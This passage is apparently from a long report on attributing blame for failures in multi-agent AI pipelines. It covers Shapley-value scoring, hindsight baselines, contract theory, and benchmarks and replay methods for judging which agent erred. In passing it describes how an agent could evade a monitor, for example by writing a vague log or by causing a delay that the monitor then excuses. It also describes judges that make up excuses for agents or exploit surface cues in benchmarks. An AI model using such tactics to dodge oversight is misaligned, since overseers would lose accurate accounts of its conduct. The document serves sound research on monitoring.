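Both effects appeared in the simulations. Calculating the Shapley value from a single estimate of the agents' behaviour typically over-blamed agents, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version never over-blamed anyone, but the total blame it assigned shrank as the uncertainty grew. A third method, which assumed the most favourable behaviour for the group as a whole, kept the total within bounds but could still over-blame an individual.

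The researchers conclude that assigning more of the blame tends to make a method less robust to uncertainty. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality were exceptions to this tendency. They were the least robust of all, and their totals fell to zero even when the monitor's estimates were only slightly uncertain.

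Assigning too little blame also does harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that it reduces the penalty for bad conduct, and an agent that writes its own log could exploit this by keeping the log vague. The right balance depends on how the score is used. An engineer deciding which agent to test first loses little by acting on a best guess, but a company considering docking a worker's pay has much better reason to use the lowest figure the evidence supports.

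The safeguard also takes a lot of computing time. With only four agents, the Blackstone-consistent Shapley value took about 92 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley value. Both require a calculation for every set of agents, and the number of sets doubles with each agent added.

### Comparing a result with what was to be expected

A different approach compares an agent's result with the result expected in the circumstances. Reinforcement learning often uses the score G − V(X), where G is the return that followed the agent's action, X is everything the agent knew when it acted, and V(X), called a baseline, is the average return in that situation.

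Suppose the courier agent in case A delivers on time in 90% of its runs, and an on-time order again counts as 1 and a late one as 0. The baseline is 0.9, so the courier gets a heavy penalty for the late order, 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, even though it caused none of the delay.

One remedy is to put more information into the baseline. In COMA, a training method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, the baseline includes what the other agents did at the same moment. The score then compares the agent's choice with the other choices it could have made, holding the other agents' actions fixed. This removes the effect of the other agents' choices at that step, but not the effect of chance events that became known later.

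*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to facts that emerge after the action. In its example, Alice joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Alice knew nothing about her teammates and expected an even chance of winning, so her baseline was 0. The win therefore gives her a score of 1, and an ordinary training method would reinforce everything she did, including her mistakes. Once the baseline includes Megan's ability, the expected result rises to nearly 1 and Alice's score falls to nearly 0.

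The new score is G − V(X, Φ), where Φ is what the monitor learns in hindsight about circumstances the agent did not cause. V(X, Φ) is a hindsight baseline, the result to expect from an agent once the monitor knows Φ. In case A, Φ is the supplier's 20-minute delay. No courier could have delivered that order on time by the usual route, so the baseline is 0 and the courier agent scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Mesnard and colleagues prove two things about this score, provided the agent's action has no bearing on Φ. Training still pushes the agent in the right direction on average, and the scores are no noisier than before:

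E[(G − V(X, Φ))²] ≤ E[(G − V(X))²].

If slow suppliers are the only reason the courier agent is ever late, its scores without hindsight are 0.1 in 90% of runs and −0.9 in the other 10%. These scores average zero, but their variance is 0.09. With hindsight, every score is 0, so this noise disappears.

For training, less noise mostly means faster learning. Mesnard and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent could pick up a key in one room, collect apples in a second and open a door with the key in a third. The door was worth 1 point. Each of the ten apples was worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random for each game, and this variation made the effect of the key hard to detect. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the hindsight method needed far fewer. When every apple was worth 1, the standard method also solved the game.

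Hindsight also helps a monitor rank couriers when one of them always collects from a slow supplier. If that courier is on time in only 60% of runs, its average score against the general expectation of 90% is −0.3, and more data would not correct this error. A baseline that includes each supplier's delay brings the average back to 0.

In training, the baseline V is the agent's own average result. A courier that is careless on every run therefore has a low baseline and scores close to 0 when it is late, because it did no worse than usual. That is fine for training, where the score only has to show which of the agent's own choices work better than others. To find careless couriers, a monitor has to calculate the baseline for a competent courier instead.

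### Facts that the agent itself influenced

The guarantee holds only if the agent's action does not affect Φ. Suppose the supplier agent took 20 minutes because the courier agent booked the warehouse's only loading bay and left it empty. A monitor that includes the supplier's delay in the baseline still calculates an expected result of 0 and a score of 0 for the courier. This excuses the courier for a failure it caused, because the monitor treats the delay as a circumstance rather than a consequence of the courier's action. Without the delay in the baseline, the courier's score would be −0.9.

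Φ and the action must be statistically independent once X is known. Mesnard and colleagues enforce this by training a second model to guess the agent's action from Φ and penalising any Φ that makes the guess easier. They tested the method on a simple task where the agent had to match a number. It received a reward blurred by random noise, plus feedback that reflected both the noise and its own choice. If all the feedback goes into the baseline, every result looks expected, so every score is 0 and the agent learns nothing, which they compare to learned helplessness. Performance fell sharply when they weakened the penalty. Even with the full penalty, Φ carried some information about the action, and when there was almost no noise the method did worse than ordinary training because it treated part of the agent's own effect as chance.

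A monitor cannot rely on a statistical test alone. If the courier agent blocks the loading bay on every run, its behaviour never varies, so it shows no correlation with the supplier's delay. The data then satisfy the condition even though the courier causes the delay. To detect this, someone has to test what happens when the bay is free, or know enough about the warehouse to work it out.

A monitor can therefore use hindsight more safely for events upstream of an agent than for events downstream. An agent often affects the work that comes after its own, but it can rarely affect work that finished before it received anything, unless it had some earlier contact, as the courier did at the loading bay. If the dispatch agent assigns an order to a vehicle on the far side of town, the courier's slow journey results from that decision, and including it in the dispatch agent's baseline would excuse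 the mistake. But if an unrelated accident closes the bridge, the monitor can safely include the closure in either agent's baseline.

Scores of this kind also miss some breaches. If the courier agent wastes 10 minutes on a day when everyone else is prompt, the order still arrives on time and the courier's score is not negative. To catch the breach, the monitor would have to check the courier's conduct directly, for example by comparing its journey with its instructions.

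### A test that separates skill from luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines the Shapley value with hindsight to divide credit among the successive actions of one agent instead of among several agents. A simulator replays a completed run, replacing some of the actions with draws from a reference policy, which defines what the agent would ordinarily have done. It reuses the original chance events where the situation is unchanged and draws new ones where it has changed. The difference between the actual return and the simulated one measures what the replaced actions contributed together, and the Shapley formula divides that contribution among them.

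The method meets four requirements. An action gets credit if it affected the outcome and none if it didn't. It gets more credit when its effect was larger, and also when the alternative to it was more probable under the reference policy.

A game with two branches tests whether a method can tell skill from luck. The agent's first action selects the branch. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether it earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides, regardless of the last action. A good method should give the first action more credit for a success on the skill branch than for one on the luck branch. It should give the last action on the luck branch no credit.

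Of the methods Li and colleagues compared, only their own both correctly gave no credit to the last action on the luck branch and separated the two first actions. The ordinary score G − V(X), averaged over chance, got the last action right but didn't separate the two first actions. Li and colleagues argue that hindsight methods such as Mesnard and colleagues' fall short because they credit each action separately and leave out what later actions contribute jointly.

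They then trained agents on a 100-step version, with 50 runs for each setting. Without random noise in the rewards, several older methods matched or beat the new one. With moderate noise, the new one did best. Its advantage was larger in another 100-step game, where only the first action mattered and the noise was heavy. The new method found the right action in every run, while two standard training methods, REINFORCE and PPO, found it in about 58% and 5% of runs. The new method required an extra simulated run for each real one, but it needed only about a quarter as many runs as PPO, so it used roughly half as much simulation in total.

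These games are very small. The method needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state, and it assumes that chance events at different steps are independent. Few companies could simulate a real warehouse, its staff and the traffic outside well enough to use it, although a pipeline made only of software agents would be easier to simulate.

The choice of reference policy can change how much credit each step receives. In a game where an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, Li and colleagues first compared a perfect 13-step run with random behaviour. Almost every step received similar credit, because a random agent would have got any of them wrong. When they instead compared the run with an agent that knows the way to the goal but ignores walls and keys, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the reference agent would have taken them too.

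The choice of reference also decides case C. If all three agents take 10 minutes on every order and the monitor compares each with its own habits, none did anything unusual, so none gets any blame. If the reference is an allowance of 5 minutes each, replacing all three delays would bring the total down to 15 minutes and save the order, but replacing only one or two would not, so each agent gets 1/3 of the blame. The allowance is the better reference for a monitor because an agent should not be able to lower its blame by being slow every day.

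### What contract theory adds

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers should pay workers whose effort they cannot observe. In the standard model, the employer sees an outcome that depends partly on the worker's effort and partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that paying for the outcome alone makes the worker carry "excess responsibility" for it, and that any further information about the worker's action, however imperfect, can make both better off.

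This became known as the informativeness principle. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, puts it this way: an extra signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the worker did beyond what the outcome x already provides. The signal is worthless when the probabilities split into two parts,

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x),

because y then depends on effort e only through x.

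Suppose a careful courier agent is late on 5% of ordinary days and a careless one on 30%. On an ordinary day, a late order is then six times as likely from the careless courier, which is fair evidence against it. But on a day when the supplier took 20 minutes, both kinds of courier are always late, so a late order is no evidence of carelessness. The supplier's delay is therefore a useful signal for scoring the courier, even though it isn't direct evidence of the courier's effort, because it changes what a late order proves. This is consistent with the hindsight baseline's score of 0.

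Holmström uses the same point to reinterpret the accounting rule that managers should answer only for what they can control. Read literally, the rule would keep the supplier's delay out of the courier's score, since the courier does not control the supplier. He argues that a score should use whatever makes it more informative, including anything that helps filter out the outside factors already affecting the outcome. Even comparing a worker with others who faced the same conditions, such as other couriers out in the same storm, can help.

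The principle also excludes uninformative details from the score. In Holmström's example, a homeowner's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest, because the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the precautions. Similarly, a monitor should not score a courier more harshly because a lost parcel was valuable, although people often punish bad luck.

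*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says the principle is widely regarded as the most robust result in its field. The original proof assumed that the worker has a single best response to the contract, an assumption Holmström himself thought very hard to check in general. Actual contracts often don't follow the principle. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often don't adjust for how other firms in the industry performed.

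Sometimes there are good reasons not to remove all the luck from a score. Holmström warns that workers who are compared with each other may stop cooperating or collude to keep standards low. Removing the effect of oil prices entirely from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, since responding to those prices is part of their job. Similarly, a courier agent that never loses points for closed bridges has no reason to check the traffic before it leaves.

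The model also helps explain why luck in a score matters more for people than for software. In Holmström's account, a worker who is indifferent to risk can take all the gains and losses, so the employer needs no further information. Training that maximises an agent's average reward treats the agent as indifferent to risk, so the main effect of luck is that training needs more runs. A human courier with rent to pay is not indifferent to risk, because an unlucky week can do harm that a later lucky week does not undo.

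A monitor that sees only joint output, such as whether the order was late, has less evidence about who was at fault. In a 1982 paper on teams, Holmström asked whether a group that divides its whole output among its members can still give each of them the right incentive. Suppose each hour of extra care by any of the three agents adds £30 to their joint earnings and costs that agent £12. The care is worth taking, but with equal shares the agent gets back only £10 and so doesn't take it. Each agent would need at least 40% of the earnings, and three such shares come to 120%. Holmström proved that, in general, no way of dividing the whole output gives every member the right incentive.

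The solution is to stop requiring the shares to add up to the total. For example, an outside party can promise each agent full pay if the output reaches a target, and keep the money if it falls short. A similar change avoids Triantafyllou and colleagues' impossibility result. Marginal contribution rewards improvement because its shares don't have to add up to the inefficiency. A company may therefore need one calculation to divide a refund and another to motivate the agents.

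A group penalty doesn't require finding out who was at fault, so it suits a monitor that sees only the final result. In case A, however, it would take the courier's pay because the supplier was slow. To spare the courier, the monitor needs at least one more fact, and the time the courier received the order would be enough.

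## Benchmarks that compare a model's verdict with a label

The scoring methods above assume that someone knows how long each agent took, or can work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Most operators have only a trace, which they usually give to a language model acting as judge. To find out how far to trust a judge, researchers collect failed runs, label the agent and step at fault in each, and count how often the judge's answer matches the label.

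### Who&When and the decisive error

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required web browsing, coding or reading files. An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the runs, and people designed those behind the other 58. Runs from the human-designed systems averaged 29 steps, compared with 9 for the others.

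Each label marks a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Write Z = 1 for a run that succeeds and Z = 0 for one that fails. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the run continue. If the new run τ̃ₜ succeeds, step t is decisive. Several steps can pass this test, so the benchmark uses the earliest:

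t\* = min{t : Z(τ̃ₜ) = 1}.

The agent that acted at step t\* is the agent at fault.

This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, and it has the same gaps. In case A, it correctly identifies the supplier agent. In case B, either of two delays alone would have made the order late, so no step is decisive, but the benchmark's format requires exactly one. If the supplier agent records the wrong street and a checking agent misses it, both steps are decisive, and the tie-break rule puts all the blame on the supplier agent.

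The annotators identified decisive errors by reading the traces and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, so a judge that disagrees with one of those labels may not be wrong.

The developers tried three ways of using a judge. It could read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time and stop when it identified the decisive error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contained the error. Reading the whole trace at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages across the two parts of the benchmark and across runs in which the judge was and wasn't told the correct answer to the task.

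### What newer models score

Newer models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on it.

| Judge | Agent, algorithm-built systems | Step, algorithm-built systems | Agent, hand-built systems | Step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
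| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

In 2025, the best step accuracies on the two parts were 25.5% and 8.8%. The new percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so a single run would change the score on the hand-built systems by 3.6 points. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to sampling chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the five models.

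Zheng and colleagues also suspected that models contain information about a failure that doesn't show up in their answers. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the failing step from the internal activations of small open models. On runs from algorithm-built systems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 12.7% of the time when asked directly, one step at a time, while a probe on the same model was right 47.6% of the time. Because the probe learned from the benchmark's labels, it may partly have learned what labelled steps tend to look like. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

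Longer runs remain difficult. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from 1,423 runs of single agents. Its software and terminal tasks took about 30 steps on average, and some runs lasted 200. In TRAVERSE, a step is a mistake if the agent committed to it, it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Because this definition rules out hindsight, it is closer to breach of duty than the Who&When definition is.

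Six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to find the first mistake in each failed run. At best, they found it in 26.8% of runs on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in only 21.9% of runs but came within three steps of it in 48.7%.

A near miss is good enough for an engineer who will read that part of the trace anyway. It is much less useful for assigning blame in a pipeline, where the step before or after the mistake may belong to a different agent and may also appear to be at fault. In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, so mistakes tend to cluster, and only the first in each cluster is new.

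Some of the low scores come from judges not flagging failed runs as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 named the step containing the mistake in only 7.2% of failed software runs, but it flagged only 31.7% of those runs. Among the runs it flagged, it named the right step about 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%. GPT-5.5 flagged far more of the failures, but about two in five of the software runs it flagged were correct.

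Judges do best on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people read failed software runs and decided whether the agent or the task itself was at fault. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best judge, which could run code and tests in the agent's environment, reached 0.83. Weaker judges tended to blame the task and made up plausible excuses for the agent. A monitor that uses a strong model can therefore already filter out broken tasks fairly well.

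### What the judge gets to see

Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. An agent's output often doesn't show whether the agent made an error or inherited one. If a courier agent drives to the wrong street, the judge needs to know which address it was given to decide whether the courier is at fault. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, developers cannot reliably assign fault from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When runs.

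That paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool logs and descriptions of each system. A judge that could search the complete trace named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30%. When the researchers removed the inputs and descriptions, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. An operator who wants to know which step went wrong should therefore record what each agent was told, which may help more than switching to a better judge. Letting the judge rerun parts of the failure raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

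*Fine-MFA* (2026) collected 270 failures of agents that act on what they see, either in a simulated physical environment or on a computer screen. Identifying the fault required the images as well as the text in 145 of these failures.

TraceElephant also uses a different rule for its labels. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. The Who&When rule assigns fault to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting that step is the earliest change that would have saved the run. The TraceElephant rule assigns fault to the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until the verifier failed to do its job.

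A judge that gives the same answer on both benchmarks is therefore right on one and wrong on the other. The TraceElephant rule, unlike the Who&When rule, is based on each agent's duties, but it assigns no fault to the agent that made up the fact, even though that agent also breached a duty. Each run has only one label, so neither benchmark can record that both agents were at fault.

### Whether one label is enough

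*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against single labels. Three hired experts spent about 346 hours in total marking every step they considered responsible for the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

Some of this disagreement is about strategy. If a team of agents starts writing code when it could have searched the web, an expert who would have searched first considers this a mistake, while another expert considers it reasonable. Both may be right, since several approaches could have worked.

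In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score each model on how closely its ranking matches the experts'. To get a model's ranking, they ask it for three answers and rank the steps by how often it names them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to placing widely agreed steps near the top. On runs of hand-built systems, random rankings scored 0.13 and the six models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On the shorter runs of automatically built systems, random rankings scored 0.31 and the best model scored 0.79. Taking one answer from each of three different models usually worked better than taking three from the same model.

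They conclude that the models are capable and did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks insisted on one right answer. That goes further than their evidence. Their score gives partial credit, so beating a random ranking is easier than naming one exact step, and a score of 0.44 still allows many errors on longer runs. Nobody reviewed the experts' disagreements, so it is also hard to know how many of the steps marked by only one expert reflect a different point of view and how many reflect a stricter or less careful reader.

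People agree more when the question is more precise. The annotators for TRAVERSE, who applied a definition and looked only for the first mistake, reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step it was. For TraceElephant, first-round agreement on the step was 0.64 on a similar scale. *CatchBench* (2026), which compares many benchmarks of this kind, describes another in which annotators marked each of 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. The experts working for In and colleagues had no such guidance, by design. Much of their disagreement is probably about what "responsible" means, and an operator could settle some of it in advance by writing down each agent's duties.

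Some failed runs have no single cause, and better instructions can't change that. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the trouble built up over several weak decisions. TRAVERSE excludes those runs when it tests whether a model can find the first mistake. In TRAIL, a set of 143 traces, 81% contain more than one marked error, and the average is four. It may also be that no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. Testing a judge only on the other 88 can't show whether it would blame an agent that wasn't at fault, as judges sometimes do.

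### How well a rule does without reading the trace

In case A, the naive monitor blamed the courier agent because it handled the order last. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that blaming the last agent would get an excellent score on some benchmarks.

SILENT-Bench is a collection of runs in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer by looking up and changing records in a database. Its silent failures are runs that miss the customer's goal without producing an error message. To find the decisive step, the researchers used replay to check, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct sequence of actions could still produce the right final records. The decisive step is the earliest change after which it could not.

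Of 596 failed runs by one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, only 66 (11.1%) had a step that ruled out success. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still within reach. For these runs, the researchers followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end of the run. On the three sets of runs where most failures are of this kind, always naming the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

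A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse than this rule, mostly because it looked for an early root cause. Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, was right on 41% of one set of airline runs, and on 85% after the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step. Most of its earlier errors therefore came from using a different definition of the decisive step rather than from misunderstanding the runs.

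Among failures with a confirmed decisive step, the step usually fell in the middle of the run, and the last-step rule did little better than chance. The high scores therefore reflect how people label omissions more than how agents fail. The share of failures with a confirmed step also varies too much to treat 11% as typical. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 36% on airline tasks and 2% on shop tasks, and for GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks it was 87%.

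Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the labels a benchmark has already published. For a run of n steps, numbered from 0, it compares the judge with three rules that always name the first step (0), the middle step ((n − 1)/2, rounded) or the last step (n − 1). It also includes a random guess, which is right 1/n of the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the rules on every run.
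2. Choose the best of the three fixed rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this for many random halves and take the average, so that the rule gets no credit for having been chosen on the same data that tests it.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the judge's. The result is the positional lift, L = Acc(f) − A_pos, where Acc(f) is the accuracy of the judge f and A_pos that of the best rule. Then test whether the difference could be due to chance.
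4. If the study compares many judges or benchmarks, apply a stricter threshold, because a few of the comparisons will look impressive by luck.

On the algorithm-built half of Who&When, the best rule that doesn't use the trace is to always name the first step, which is right 15.9% of the time. A judge that scores 30% has a lift of about 14 points over that rule. On the hand-built systems, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, which is better than the best result from 2025, 8.8%.

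The researchers applied the correction to 30 pairings of a method with a fixed rule. The method kept a clear advantage over the rule in only six, all of which involved judges looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. None of the methods they ran on agents' traces kept a clear advantage. One published method, run with its official code, scored 15.1% on the algorithm-built half of Who&When, just below the rule.

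The better methods keep much of their accuracy after the correction for guessing where labels fall. Several other published systems score well above the positional rules, and the best reaches 51.6% on that same half, more than three times the rule's accuracy. The commercial models tested by Zheng and colleagues also beat the rules, with up to 52.4% on algorithm-built systems and 39.3% on hand-built ones, although they were tested on only part of the benchmark.

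SILENT-Bench also shows how hard it is to notice a silent failure. Mistral-24B, acting as judge, called 99% of the runs failures, so its verdicts were no use to an operator. The best single signal came from comparing the agent's internal activations with those from runs known to have succeeded. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, against 64% for picking the longer transcript. Even so, if 5% of runs fail and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the successful ones, three in four of its alerts are false. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people should review.

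### When researchers plant the errors

Benchmark developers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made from tasks in 26 other benchmarks, covering text, images and video. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, make the agent commit an error there, and let it continue until it fails, so they know which step is at fault.

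Planting an error can leave traces unrelated to the error. Xu and Gao (2026) developed four tests in *Auditing Failure Attribution* to tell whether a judge compared the faulty step with the rest of the run or picked up on a surface cue.

**Input restriction** checks whether part of the trace is enough to predict the label. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time and never compares steps. They tried it on the two text-based systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks, and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs when given the whole run.

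ALFAgent also had an even simpler cue. After the developers planted an error, the agent continued without recording any reasoning. Choosing the last step that contained reasoning, regardless of its content, was right in 310 of the 311 runs.

The classifier could score highly because the errors are obvious or because the planting process left traces, and Xu and Gao acknowledge that they can't separate the two. In one run, for example, the agent picks up a CD when the task was to fetch a phone, which a careful reader might find odd even without seeing the other steps. Under either explanation, a judge can get a perfect score without comparing steps.

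To test for **cue following**, researchers move the cue, leave the error in place, and check whether the judge's answer changes. Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task, so that the reasoning continued to the last step. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, were hardly affected. Their accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points, respectively, and none of their 361 previously correct answers moved to the last step. Rewording the faulty step also made almost no difference to them.

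Judges trained on the benchmark's own labels gave very different results. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each. All four versions scored at least 99.7% on the original runs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, so they would have looked like the best judges available on a leaderboard. With the extra text, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. Before its training, Qwen3-8B had lost only 4.5 points on the same text, so the training caused most of its drop.

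**Residual accuracy** is a judge's accuracy on the runs that a simple rule gets wrong. The judge's overall advantage over the rule is G − L, where G is the share of runs that only the judge gets right and L is the share that only the rule gets right. Reporting only one of these two measures would be misleading. In 168 runs of a video-analysis agent, GPT-4.1 found the error in 27 of the 45 runs that the last-step rule got wrong (60%), but missed it in 39 runs that the rule got right. Overall, it was right on 12 fewer runs than the rule, a difference of 7.1 percentage points.

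**Aggregation** checks whether a ranking depends on the mixture of runs or the choice of score. It matters most for AFTraj, a benchmark that combines planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A judge sees each run unfold and has to say when the first error occurs. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that reads only the words of the current turn, and with two stronger methods: a probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with no special training.

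| Failed runs | Classifier reading one turn | GPT-4.1 | Probe on Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 63.9% |
| 55 natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% | 30.9% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

GPT-4.1 and the one-turn classifier tie exactly, but only because of AFTraj's mix of planted errors and natural failures. The classifier leads by 17.6 points on planted errors and trails by 34.5 on natural failures. If w is the share of planted errors, the two tie when 17.6w = 34.5(1 − w), or w ≈ 66%. Planted errors make up 66.3% of AFTraj. The probe would lose first place to DeepSeek V4 Pro if that share fell below 63%.

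The row for natural failures matters most to an operator, whose pipeline has no planted errors unless someone is trying to sabotage it. Both methods trained on labelled runs do much worse on natural failures than on planted ones, while the two language models without such training are less affected. Part of the gap may come from the type of task, since all the coding failures in AFTraj are planted and most of the natural failures come from a different kind of task. When Xu and Gao looked only at that kind of task, the gap shrank a lot, and the sample was too small to be sure of what remained. In a larger set of 468 failures from that kind of task, however, the words of a turn helped a classifier find planted errors but not natural ones.

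These findings cast doubt on some strong results from trained judges. *AgenTracer* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters beats much larger commercial ones on Who&When by up to 18%, after training on runs that its developers labelled by replay and by planting faults. But Who&When consists of natural failures, so artefacts of planting are unlikely to explain that advantage. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a method to recognise faulty steps from a model's internal activations. It reports beating the strongest competitor on Who&When by 5.65 points on algorithm-built systems and 9.19 on hand-built ones.

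Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on natural failures in software and terminal tasks. They report that it locates mistakes better than the large judges, even in scientific tasks it had never seen. They then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On one set of terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. This suggests that Scout learned more than quirks of the labels, but choosing a good attempt depends on recognising success, which is easier than finding the step that went wrong.

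The choice of score can hide the opposite error, blaming too many agents. In Aegis, a benchmark of conversations among several agents, a judge has to name every agent at fault. The usual score, micro-F1, combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of guilty agents caught. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and that a rule of blaming every agent scored 49.2%. When they counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%. The rule does well on micro-F1 because it catches nearly all the guilty agents, but just over half of its accusations were false, even after the researchers corrected for differences in how names were written.

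## Experiments that rerun the failure with one step changed

Most labels in these benchmarks come from someone reading a trace and imagining what would have happened if one step had been different. Researchers can test that guess by replaying the run with that step changed. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to confirm some of the labels in SILENT-Bench. A newer benchmark, ReplayRCA, uses replay to score diagnoses without labels.

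### How a replay works

Suppose the dispatch agent assigned an order to a van on the far side of town, and the order arrived late. To find out whether that choice mattered, an engineer would:

1. Record everything the run depended on, including the agents' messages, the replies from models and tools, and the contents of the database.
2. Restore the state from just before the dispatch agent chose the van.
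3. Change the choice to a nearer van, or ask the agent to choose again.
4. Let the dispatch and courier agents carry on by themselves.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, because the agents may act differently each time.
6. Do the same with the original choice, and compare how often the order arrives on time.

Many studies leave out the last step. Without it, the engineer can't tell whether the nearer van saved the order or the second attempt went better by chance.

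There are two common ways to restore a state. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, restart the whole system and intercept each request it sends to a model or tool. Their software, SymTrace, checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded reply. At the step under test, it switches back to live models and tools. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, instead save a checkpoint at every step and load the one they need. Adding checkpoints to an existing agent system took them considerable engineering work.

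### Imagined reruns and known answers

Some methods that use the word "counterfactual" do not rerun the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one called EMFA, in which a language model traces the final error back through the steps that fed into it and looks for loops where the agents made no progress. The model selects up to four candidate steps, then judges whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure.

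With GPT-4o, EMFA identified the labelled step in 50.0% of the Who&When runs from algorithm-built systems and 32.8% of those from hand-built ones. The tracing helps, since accuracy fell to 29.4% and 19.0% when the model picked candidates without it. But the benchmark's annotators also had to imagine what a repair would change. EMFA's score therefore measures how well the model's predictions agree with the annotators', and both may be wrong about what the agents would have done.

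*CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the later steps where the system allows it and otherwise has a model predict the result. Anyone acting on its verdict should know whether it came from a rerun or a prediction.

*AgenTracer* labels failures by correcting a step and rerunning the agents from there. An analyser model reads the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. It then proposes a small correction to one step at a time, starting with the first. The first correction that leads to success determines the label. Together, this method and the errors that the project planted produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

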